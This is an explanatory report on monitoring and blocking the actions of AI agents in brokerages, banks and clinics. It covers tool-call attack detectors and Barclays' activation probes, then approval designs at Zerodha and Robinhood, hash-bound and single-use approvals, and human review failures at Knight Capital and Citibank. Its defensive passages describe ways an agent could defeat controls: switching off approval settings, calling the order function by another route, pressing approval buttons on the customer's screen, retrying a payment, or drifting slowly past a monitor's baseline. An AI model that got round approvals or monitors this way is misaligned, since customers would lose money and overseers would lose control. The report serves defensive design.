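Detectors in recent experiments had false positive rates far above 0.1%. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes a detector that turns the inputs and results of each tool call into numbers that represent their meaning, combines them across a session and classifies the session as normal or attacked. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks, such as managing files and searching databases, and uses MCP's format for tool calls. In the attacked sessions, the attackers had changed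 the tools' inputs, outputs or both.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, looked for agents' own errors instead of attacks. They took correct records of agents' work, changed one step in each and had a language model continue from the mistake. The resulting faults included wrong inputs, pointless loops and continuing after the task was finished. The researchers then trained a small language model to detect the faulty records and identify the step where each went wrong.

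| Test | Normal records | Wrongful or faulty records | Detected | Normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 605 | 3,797 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 502 | 497 | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, TrajBench | 31,742 | 31,742 | 82.5% | About 17% (estimated) |

The Zavrak rows show results for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. It did better on RAS-Eval than the study's more elaborate neural networks. Random forest, a related method, caught more attacks (96.6%) but also flagged 19.1% of normal sessions. ATBench was harder because its sessions were short, usually two or three calls, and its attacks were subtler.

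Liu and colleagues report that 82.9% of the records their model flagged were faulty, but they don't give a false positive rate. Half of the records in their dataset were faulty, so this implies that the model also flagged roughly 17% of the normal ones. Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where faults are far rarer.

The same is true of Zavrak's best result. If a firm ran 100,000 sessions a day and attackers interfered with 10 of them, a detector with the RAS-Eval rates would raise about 9 correct alerts and 7,100 false ones. An earlier study that Zavrak cites had a still higher false positive rate, wrongly flagging 66.7% of harmless records. All of these tests used research data, so the rates in a bank or hospital could be better or worse.

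The experiments show that a monitor needs the content of an agent's calls to detect attacks well. When Zavrak gave one of the neural networks only details such as which tool the agent called and how long the response was, it scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the content of the calls, it scored 0.917. The attacks usually changed the content of the calls without changing which tools the agent used. A monitor in a bank or hospital would therefore need to read private data such as account numbers and diagnoses, which would make it another program with wide access to that data.

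Specialised training also helped. Before training, the small model that Liu and colleagues used caught 69% of the faulty records, and another general-purpose model of similar size caught 28%. After training, their model also identified the faulty step in 54% of the records, compared with less than 10% for every untrained model.

Zavrak's detector runs only after the session ends, so it suits an investigation but can't prevent a sale. Liu and colleagues' detector checks the record at intervals and can halt the agent before its next step, then return it to the point before the error. Returning the agent to that point works well for a draft order, which the software can delete, but not for an email that has reached a stranger.

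### What Barclays built

Logs show a decision only after the model has produced a call. Mannix (2026) reported in the trade publication Risk.net on 19 October that the British bank Barclays had a research system that "reads the mind" of agents and flags when they are about to do something risky (*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*).

The system is probably the one in Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper that two quantitative analysts at Barclays published in May. It matches Risk.net's description, and the site also promotes a podcast with the two analysts about their method, alongside its article *The AI bot that left the garage*. The method works in four steps:

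1. Just before the agent acts, the software records the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into simpler parts, turns them into a long list of features. Only a few are active at a time, and some have a recognisable meaning, such as passwords or account logins.
3. Two simple classifiers, called probes, read the features. One estimates whether the model needs to call a tool, and the other rates the next call as low, medium or high risk.
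4. The monitor could use these estimates to allow the call, send it for review or block it.

Tatsat and Shater tested the probes on two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, using public records of agents' work from Nvidia. The risk probe rated 90.3% of calls correctly on GPT-OSS and 88.5% on Gemma, but most calls were low-risk, so a probe that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. On GPT-OSS, the probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and wrongly rated 20 of the other 918 as high-risk. On Gemma, it recognised 61 of 89 and wrongly rated 30 of the other 915 as high-risk.

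These ratings describe how serious a call's consequences could be, not whether the call is wrong. Tatsat and Shater used keywords to label the calls, rating lookups mostly low-risk and rating logins and messages to outsiders high-risk. A legitimate login and a thief's would get the same label. A firm might learn nearly as much from its own list of functions, since `transfer_cash` clearly has more serious consequences than a function that reads a balance.

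The other probe may detect when an agent skips a call it needed, which logs can't show. If the agent answers a question about a patient from memory instead of opening the record, for example, the log contains no call to flag. In one test, GPT-OSS skipped 343 necessary calls, and the probe gave a warning in about 258 of those cases. But it also gave false alarms. In the main test on the same model, it signalled a need for a tool in 225 of 966 steps that didn't require one.

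Simpler probes that read the activations directly were more accurate on the Nvidia data. Tatsat and Shater kept the autoencoder because it shows a reviewer which features triggered a warning, while a direct probe gives only a score. Both need access to the model's internals. A bank has this access to an open model it runs itself, but would need the developer's cooperation for a commercial model accessed over the internet. The paper reports no tests on the bank's own systems.

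### New features and slow changes

A new AI feature has no history, so nobody knows what normal use looks like in its first weeks, when its developers have had the least chance to find mistakes. The brokerage could use the activity of employees who do the same job as a baseline, but an assistant may work a hundred times faster than they do and would look abnormal from the start.

A monitor that learned from other tasks may not help much. When Zavrak trained and tested a detector on the same set of tasks, it scored 0.992 using the content of calls and 0.898 using only details outside that content. On tasks it hadn't seen, it scored 0.891 and 0.640. A monitor that performs well in a supplier's demonstration could therefore do much worse on a new feature.

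The brokerage can rely on fixed limits at first and let the assistant only prepare drafts while it collects a few months of records. Someone then needs to review those records, because any undetected misuse in them becomes part of the baseline. The brokerage may have to start again when a supplier replaces the underlying model, since the new one may make more or different calls for the same request.

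Firms usually update a baseline as habits change, but a harmful change that happens slowly can then become part of the baseline. Suppose a monitor flags any day on which the assistant prepares 50% more orders than its average over the previous 30 days. If the number of orders grows by 1% a day, each day's total is only about 16% above that average, so the monitor never raises an alert, even though the assistant is preparing nearly 38 times as many orders after a year as it was at the start.

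The brokerage could catch this by also comparing the assistant's activity with its activity in a fixed period that somebody has reviewed. But the fixed baseline would also flag legitimate growth, and eventually it would flag almost every day. A person has to decide when the new level of activity is acceptable, and they need to know why it rose.

### Harm that looks like ordinary work

An attack that changes one detail can be hard to detect. In one of Zavrak's tests, the detector caught 87% of the attacks that changed both a tool's inputs and its results, but only 37% of those that changed the inputs alone. The 37% figure is rough because it comes from only 57 cases. The detector probably missed more of these attacks because replacing one file name or identifier with another changes the content very little. In a brokerage, the equivalent would be an order for the wrong company at a normal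 price and amount. The payment for the forged invoice would also look normal because it resembles many other payments to listed suppliers.

When an AI feature makes the same error with every customer, a monitor that looks for differences is even less likely to detect it, because the wrong treatment is the norm. The identity-checking agents made this kind of error under their outdated policy.

Random checks can find this kind of error because they don't depend on anything looking strange. Suppose 1% of a clinic's renewals are wrong. If a pharmacist reviews 50 renewals chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 39%, and with 300 renewals it is about 95%. The reviewer must be able to recognise the error, perhaps by asking the patient about a pregnancy that isn't in the record. Random checks also don't work for very rare errors. If one renewal in 100,000 is wrong, a sample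 of 300 will almost certainly contain none.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Even when a monitor detects the right thing, a person or an automated control has to act on it in time. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a brokerage whose trades made up about a tenth of American share trading, lost control of the ordinary, non-AI software that sent its orders to market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes warnings that nobody acted on and a response that was much slower than the harm.

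Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the software, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so certain customer orders now activated it. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order. Knight had moved the code that counted those shares in 2005 and never retested the function, so it kept sending orders.

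At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began emailing a group of employees. The emails named the order software and an error, "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function. The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the whole event by making them part of its monitoring.

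After the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their tool displayed positions after trades had taken place. It sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

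Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Over about 45 minutes, that software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If those positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

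While orders were still going out, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse because it activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for when employees should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The damage in such a case is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes to notice and stop it. Suppose a brokerage lets an assistant trade on its own, and a fault makes it place 100 unwanted orders of $400 every minute. If people take 45 minutes to stop it, the unwanted trades total $1.8 million. If software stops it after five seconds, they total about $3,300. Some banks have also limited how long an agent can run, which reduces the total when nobody notices the fault.

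An automatic stop has to be accurate enough that the firm leaves it switched on. A stop that reacts to unusual trading would trigger on busy days, but some failures can be detected without a baseline of normal trading. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its software with the orders entering it, even though another part of its system had detected that the customers' orders were complete. A brokerage could run this comparison on its assistant. If customers have accepted 100 sales and the order system is about to send a 101st, the software can stop sending orders without waiting for someone to read an email.

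## What it takes to stop an AI feature from executing an action

At a brokerage, an execution block requires the customer to accept each sale before it goes ahead. Unlike a monitor, the block doesn't have to recognise harmful sales, because every sale has to wait. The brokerage can compare its outgoing orders with the sales its customers accepted only if acceptance is required for every sale.

An AI feature is under an execution block if it can prepare a regulated action but cannot, through any sequence of calls available to it, make that action take effect without a separate act by an authorised person. The definition covers sequences because two calls that each look harmless can together execute a trade. Suppose the brokerage's assistant cannot call `submit_order` but can change account settings. If it turns off the approval requirement and the order system then sends its draft automatically,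 the assistant has executed the sale. The calls available to an AI feature also include any it can make through other programs on the customer's computer.

An order takes effect when the brokerage sends it to market, a prescription when it reaches the pharmacy, and a credit refusal when the lender sends the letter.

The person has to approve the action after its details are settled. When a customer types "sell 100 shares", no order exists yet, and the model may still draft one for 1,000. The person also needs authority over that particular action. Only the doctor can release a morphine prescription, and a second AI agent that reviews the draft can't approve it in the doctor's place, however accurate the agent is.

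### Caps, delays, cancellations and kill switches

Firms often describe other safeguards as execution blocks. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if nobody does anything.

| Control | Result if nobody does anything |
|---|---|
| Spending cap | Every action below the cap takes effect |
| Delay | The action takes effect when the time runs out |
| Cancellation afterwards | The action has already taken effect |
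| Kill switch | The AI feature keeps acting |
| Execution block | The action remains a draft |

A spending cap limits the size of a loss, but an assistant that trades alone could still sell a customer's entire $1,600 holding in two days under a daily limit of $1,000. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* that customers using Robinhood's virtual credit card for AI agents can set a monthly cap or ask for an alert when a purchase exceeds a chosen amount. They can also choose to approve every purchase, which is the only one of these three options that is a block.

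A delay gives the customer time to object, but if the brokerage holds each order for ten minutes and then sends it, a customer who is asleep has no protection. The brokerage could turn the delay into a block by letting the order lapse after ten minutes unless the customer approves it.

Cancellation can stop only the part of an action that has not yet been executed. Once the market has filled an order to sell 100 shares at $4, the customer can only buy them back, which costs $40 more than the sale brought in if the price has risen to $4.40.

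A kill switch stops an AI feature from starting new actions. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of pre-release terms for employees who tested its trading agent, warned that disabling the agent would not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. The public terms may differ. A brokerage could build a switch that also cancels open orders, but the switch couldn't reverse completed trades.

### Zerodha's "read-only" connection

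The Indian brokerage Zerodha runs Kite MCP, a service that connects customers' accounts to assistants such as Claude. Zerodha promises "read-only access" on its product page. On its support page, it also describes all operations as read-only, except for "good till triggered" (GTT) orders, and it lists setting up these orders among the service's uses. A GTT order is an instruction to place an order later, when a share reaches a chosen price.

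Zerodha's other descriptions don't fully agree. In the forum thread *Zerodha's Claude AI portfolio advisor*, someone who appears to be on the company's staff tells a customer that an assistant can't place orders unless the customer has granted permission for that function, and that it asks for consent before each action. This describes a confirmation in the AI application, which the Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require. If the application lets a customer approve a function permanently, later calls may go through without confirmation.

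The documentation for the underlying software, Zerodha's *Kite MCP Server* (2025), lists functions for placing both ordinary and GTT orders. Zerodha's hosted version leaves out "potentially destructive trading operations", but the documentation doesn't specify which. The hosted service probably still lets an assistant create GTT orders, because the support page, which is the most specific account, makes an exception for them, and Zerodha's blog repeats it.

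Zerodha's permission limit stops the assistant from even preparing an ordinary order. GTT orders have no permission limit and, going by Zerodha's own descriptions, no execution block. Calling the assistant "read-only" is therefore wrong on the point that matters most to a customer who wants analysis and no trades.

### Robinhood's own agents and outside agents

Robinhood (2026) announced on 27 May that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers, balances and order history. But it can trade only with the money in its separate account, so that account's balance caps the funds available to it.

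Robinhood's trading agents show why a preview is weaker than a block. At launch, Robinhood said agents would preview orders for customers "when appropriate". Its *Trading with your agent* lists separate functions for the agent to call, including `review_equity_order`, which simulates an order and returns warnings, and `place_equity_order`, which places one. The agent could call the second without the first. Robinhood warned customers that an agent they had told to act without approval could trade without their confirmation. Whether a person saw the order first therefore depended on the agent's instructions, which a model can misread and injected text can override.

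On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced its own agents, which customers set up inside its app. The customer approves each trade by default but can turn this off at any time. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described this approval as opt-in, but Robinhood's current product page, *Put institutional power to work*, also lists it as the default.

Customers with outside agents may not have this option. According to Robinhood documentation cited by Finder, a product comparison site, approvals are still rolling out for these accounts and some customers lack them. Outside agents could trade only shares at launch but can now also trade options and cryptocurrency. Robinhood also states that it doesn't control, supervise or monitor these agents, so some may trade without either customer approval or monitoring by Robinhood.

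Another Robinhood AI feature, the Cortex Assistant, has a stricter design. It fills in an order for the customer, but under Robinhood's terms nothing executes until the customer presses the final confirmation button.

| AI feature | What it can do by itself | Execution block? |
|---|---|---|
| Zerodha's hosted Kite MCP | Read the account and probably create GTT orders | No, for GTT orders |
| Robinhood's Cortex Assistant | Fill in an order | Yes |
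| Robinhood's own agents, approvals on | Prepare a trade | Yes, if the agent can't change or avoid the setting |
| Robinhood's own agents, approvals off | Trade in the separate account | No |
| Outside agents at Robinhood, without approvals | Trade in the separate account | No |

An approval setting also has to keep blocking unapproved actions when part of the system fails. Robinhood warned employee testers in its terms that the setting was unfinished and that the agent might trade with real money without approval while it was unavailable. That was a test with volunteers, but a finished product should hold every order until the approval step works again.

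Finder reports that about 200,000 customers had opened one of these accounts and that their agents had traded more than $1.6 billion. Robinhood reports almost 30 million uses a day, but these are calls to its functions, many of which only read data rather than place trades. In June 2026 a group of House Democrats asked the SEC's chair to explain by 31 July how the agency oversees this kind of trading.

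### Tying an approval to one action

An approval step gives little protection if the software can change the order after the customer accepts it. European payment law addresses this with a rule called dynamic linking, which has applied since September 2019. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, a bank that authenticates an online payment must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. A thief who intercepts the code for a €50 electricity bill can't use it to send €5,000 elsewhere. The regulation exempts some payments, including many online payments of up to €30, where banks can rely on caps instead.

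A brokerage could apply the same idea to share orders, although an order has more details to fix than a payment:

1. The order system stores the draft and shows the customer the account, the company, whether the order buys or sells, the quantity, the lowest acceptable price and the expiry time.
2. It calculates a hash of these details. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code.
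3. When the customer accepts, the system records the approval together with the hash, the customer's identity and the time.
4. Just before sending the order, the system recalculates the hash from what it is about to send. It sends the order only if the hash matches an unused approval, and it marks that approval as used.

The order system has to produce the customer's approval screen from the same stored details it uses to execute the order. If the AI assistant writes the summary instead, the customer may read "sell 100 shares" and approve an order for 120.

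A hash alone doesn't prove who approved a draft, because anyone can calculate one. An assistant that could edit both the draft and the approval record could replace the hash with one that matches the edited draft. The brokerage can prevent this by storing approvals where the assistant can't change them. It can also have the customer's device sign the hash with a secret key, so that other systems can verify the approval without trusting the database.

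### A quantity that changes after approval

Suppose the assistant drafts an order to sell 100 shares at $4 or more, and the customer accepts it. The assistant then changes the quantity to 120. The hashes below are made up, and real ones are much longer.

| Event | Order | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer accepts the draft | Sell 100 shares | `a91f` | The system records an approval for `a91f` |
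| The assistant revises the draft | Sell 120 shares | `27d0` | No approval exists for `27d0` |
| The order system checks the draft before sending it | Sell 120 shares | `27d0` | The system refuses to send it |
| The customer sees and accepts the new draft | Sell 120 shares | `27d0` | The system sends it once |

The brokerage's $500 limit would not have blocked the change, since 120 shares are worth only $480. A weaker approval step might not have blocked it either. If the system had recorded only that the customer approved "draft 58", and the assistant had then edited that draft, the larger order would have gone to market under the customer's approval of the smaller one.

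The same problem arises when an approval refers to something by name. A customer may approve a payment to "Bob", and somebody may then change Bob's bank details in the address book. The approval should therefore cover the account number itself. *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, shows the user the values that names stand for and freezes the complete call while the user decides. The approval then permits that exact call once. Before running it, the software checks the firm's fixed rules again, so the user's approval can't override them.

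*Trident* also shows that a strong approval mechanism can fall short of an execution block. When every input to a call comes from a trusted source, the software approves the call on the user's behalf. This spares people routine questions, but a brokerage that needs a person's decision on every order would have to turn off automatic approval for orders.

Even an exact approval can leave the customer exposed to a price change. If the customer approves a sale at whatever price the market offers, and the price falls from $4 to $3 before the order goes out, the hash still matches and the customer receives $300 instead of $400. A minimum price prevents this, and a short expiry time makes it less likely. The next section discusses whether customers read the details before they accept.

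### A second route to the same function

The simplest way around a block is to reach the function behind it by another route. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approvals in AI workflows, gives the example of an agent that writes code, which a person must approve before it is merged into the main version. If the agent holds the credential for merging, it can call the merge function directly and skip the approval.

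The fix is to give the credential only to the component that checks approvals. In the brokerage, the order system would refuse any order from the assistant that lacks a matching approval, whichever interface it came through. This applies complete mediation to the last step before the market. The brokerage also needs to find the other interfaces, such as an old connection for business customers or a bulk order upload tool. It can test each one with the assistant's own credentials and repeat the test whenever it adds a function to the product.

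In such a test, a firm should consider that Zerodha lets customers generate their own keys and run the server on their own computers, which gives them the trading functions missing from the hosted version. Zerodha offers this openly and the customer has to set it up, so the agent hasn't evaded anything. But a promise about the hosted service doesn't apply to an assistant connected this way.

The server's documentation suggests making a read-only version by excluding functions by name, and its example excludes `place_order`, `modify_order` and `cancel_order`. Someone who copied that list would leave `place_gtt_order` available. A list of permitted functions would avoid this because it would block any function not on it.

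### Agents that operate the customer's own screen

An agent that controls the customer's browser can press the approval button itself. As with logins, the order system can't easily distinguish the agent's click from the customer's, so even an approval that matches the order exactly may not come from a person.

The brokerage can move the approval to something the agent can't operate, for example by sending the full order to the customer's phone and requiring a fingerprint there. The American rules on controlled-substance prescriptions similarly let a doctor sign with a token separate from the computer. A phone helps less if the agent also controls it, and a physical security key may then be better.

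The message on the phone has to include the order details, because the customer can't tell from a six-digit code alone what it authorises. The brokerage should require the same proof before anyone turns approvals off. Otherwise, an agent that can't approve a trade could turn approvals off and trade without them.

Requiring a person to act makes trading slower, and some customers will dislike it. But the alternatives are weak because actions on a live website often can't be undone. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that use a model to predict the result of a click before making it. That may prevent some mistakes, but the prediction is still a machine's judgment, so it can't replace the person's act.

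### One approval, two payments

An agent that gets no reply to a call can't tell whether the call worked, and it may try again. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe a customer who confirms one transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost. When the agent asks again, the system issues a new token based on the same confirmation, and another $500 leaves the account. A check for reused tokens misses the second transfer because the agent used each token only once.

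Xu and colleagues tested how often agents make such requests. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each one uncertain.

| What the agent experienced | Runs in which it requested the same action again |
|---|---|
| The confirmation of success got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Another agent took over, or the system restarted | 24% |

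Overall, the agents repeated the request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. Every run included a disruption, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. But a bank that handles millions of payments will have some timeouts every day. Permission checks don't solve the problem of repeated requests. In a related test, Progent, which writes permissions for each task, let every repeat through because a repeat of an allowed transfer is also allowed.

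The repair, which Xu and colleagues call CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval:

1. The system creates one record for the customer's confirmation, with the exact action and the number of times it may happen. A repeated request leads back to this record instead of creating a new one.
2. Before it contacts the bank, the system marks the record as in progress. Only one process can do this, so two copies of the agent can't both proceed.
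3. The system sends the transfer with a key derived from the record, and every retry carries the same key. A bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result without moving the money again.
4. When the bank's receipt arrives with that key, the system marks the record as complete.

If the customer really does want to send another $500, a second confirmation creates a second record.

CapLease prevented every duplicate in the tests, including 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the software at awkward moments. It added about a millisecond to each action. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records worked equally well, so a firm doesn't need a new kind of token. The bank must still honor the key. If it doesn't, the record limits how many times the system starts a transfer, but a retry after a lost reply can still pay twice.

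The system must also recognise the same action when an agent phrases it differently. Xu and colleagues wrote matching rules for each tool, which reduced the share of undetected repeats from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules did not wrongly match any of 324 pairs of calls with different effects.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, has a simpler rule. It uses up an approval even if the call fails, so the agent can't retry without asking the person again. But if a transfer goes through and the app reports a failure because the bank's reply got lost, the customer may approve another transfer and pay twice. The app should therefore check with the bank before asking for another approval.

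Approval records also need protection from the agent's recovery tools. Software that returns an agent to an earlier point may restore a history in which the customer's approval is still unused, even though the agent has since used it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping each approval, and the number of times the agent has used it, in storage that is outside the prompt and that the agent can't change.

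### Orders that wait for a price

Once the assistant creates a scheduled or conditional order, the order can execute without anyone doing anything more. If a share trades at $4 and the assistant creates an order to sell when the price falls to $3.99, the sale could go through within minutes. A firm may still treat the order as preparation because no trade happens when the assistant creates it.

Software may decide whether to ask for approval based on whether a function is labeled read-only. When Xu and colleagues tested functions with real effects that were wrongly labeled read-only, unsafe actions went through in 97% of 9,584 cases, compared with none when the labels were correct.

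The fix is to classify each function by whether a person still has to act before the result takes effect. Creating a GTT order would then need approval, just as placing an ordinary order does, and the approval would cover the trigger price, quantity, lowest acceptable price and expiry date. Changing the order later would need a new approval. Deleting it may need one too, because a customer may rely on a standing sell order to limit losses. Zerodha's software has separate functions for creating, changing and deleting GTT orders.

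Execution blocks are harder to apply to repeating instructions. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, in which an agent repeatedly carries out a strategy, for example by checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold. The terms for employee testers described automations that could run every minute and place one or more trades each time. With approvals off, an automation that bought $100 of shares every minute could spend $39,000 in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, if the account held that much.

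Requiring the customer to approve each trade would preserve the block, but a trade that the agent finds overnight might have to wait until the customer wakes up, and the price may have moved by then. The brokerage could instead ask the customer to approve the whole instruction once, with a limit on total spending, a maximum number of trades and an end date. The customer's control then depends on how specific the instruction is. "Buy $100 of this share whenever it falls 2% in a day" fixes the share, the amount and the condition in advance, so one approval can cover every purchase. An instruction to look for opportunities overnight leaves all three to the model. No trades have been chosen when the customer approves that instruction, so only the spending limit, the maximum number of trades and the end date restrict what the agent can do.

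## Whether human approval catches wrong actions

When an AI feature can only prepare an action, a wrong action still takes effect if the person reviewing it accepts it. Approval stops the action only if four conditions hold:

1. The person sees what the action will really do.
2. The person has the knowledge and the time to judge it.
3. The person is willing to refuse when it is wrong.
4. The person can refuse without penalty.

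A wrong action can get through if any one of the four conditions fails. If each condition held independently for 90% of wrong actions, approval would stop about 66% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Reviewers may lack the knowledge or the time to catch a wrong action. A customer who approves a sale at home has plenty of time but may not know whether the sale is wise, while a loan officer knows what to look for but may have hundreds of files to review.

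### Three approvals of a $900 million mistake

In August 2020 Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders a routine interest payment of $7.8 million. Instead it paid off the entire $894 million loan, which wasn't due until 2023, according to East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022).

In his February 2021 findings, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, explained how this happened. To make the interest payment in the bank's loan software, staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. Diverting the principal required filling in three fields, but the employee who entered the payment filled in only one. A second employee checked the entry and a senior manager approved it. All three believed that the one field was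 enough.

The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm, but it didn't show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the correct payment would have triggered the same warning, so the warning gave staff no reason to stop.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022. Citibank settled with all ten that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

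Extra reviewers, like a second monitor, help only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, three reviewers will all miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If all three misunderstand the screen in the same way, they will miss it every time. This could happen if a firm gives several employees the same misleading summary from an AI assistant.

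The first condition is fairly easy to improve. An approval screen built from the stored order can show the approver what will happen, and the words "$894 million will leave the bank" would probably have exposed the Revlon mistake. But two years later, a trader in another part of the same banking group saw a correct total and still approved the trade.

### 711 warnings and one correct total

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, and so created a basket worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the firm, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what the trader saw:

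1. The trader checked the basket's size in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by a price. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. This looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.
2. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest.
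3. Some of the warnings came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. These cancelled $248 billion of the orders.
4. A last pop-up gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

Because of the misleading field, the first condition was not met. The second was not met either, because the list of warnings would have taken about 36 minutes to read at three seconds per warning. The trader's failure to notice the final total is harder to excuse, since the total took only a glance to read and was more than 3,000 times the intended sale. But the trader had already checked the size once and was probably no longer looking for a mistake.

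The same trader found the error eleven minutes after placing the order. A separate risk screen should have shown that the desk stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares, but it showed a fast-growing $800 million position in the opposite direction. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order about three minutes later, and it lost $48 million.

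The FCA found that the pop-up was poorly designed and that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013. The FCA imposed a penalty of £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, imposed a further £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

### Drug warnings that doctors override

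Hospitals have studied the effect of frequent warnings for much longer. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can usually override the warnings. When most warnings turn out not to matter, people pay less attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts make overriding a habit, so that doctors also overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

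Doctors override alerts at high rates almost everywhere. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. But the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, so the override rate doesn't show how many mistakes doctors made.

At one large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, but pharmacists who reviewed some of the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. A single combination of blood thinners caused nearly half of the alerts, and the software often didn't account for facts about the patient that made a combination safe.

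*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 31.8% exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

Doctors pay more attention when a warning fits the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers that appeared only for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Even with this targeting, acceptance varied widely, from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology.

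### Doctors who receive wrong AI advice

Doctors with automation bias trust the software too much, unlike those with alert fatigue, who ignore it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of automation bias: following incorrect advice, and missing a problem because the software didn't flag it. Both matter for an approval step, since the AI feature may draft the wrong action or leave out the fact that would have shown the action was wrong.

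Several recent randomised studies have measured the first kind. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians handled three cases without AI, then six with it. They read each patient's details before seeing the AI's predictions, so they had the evidence they needed to disagree. When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered the accuracy of their treatment decisions from 62% to 50%.

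In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received correct recommendations, while the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored about 12 points lower. The study had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than receiving bad advice.

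*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to consultations and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the doctors who appeared to follow bad advice would therefore have made the same mistake alone. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

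| Study | Participants | Result without wrong advice | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
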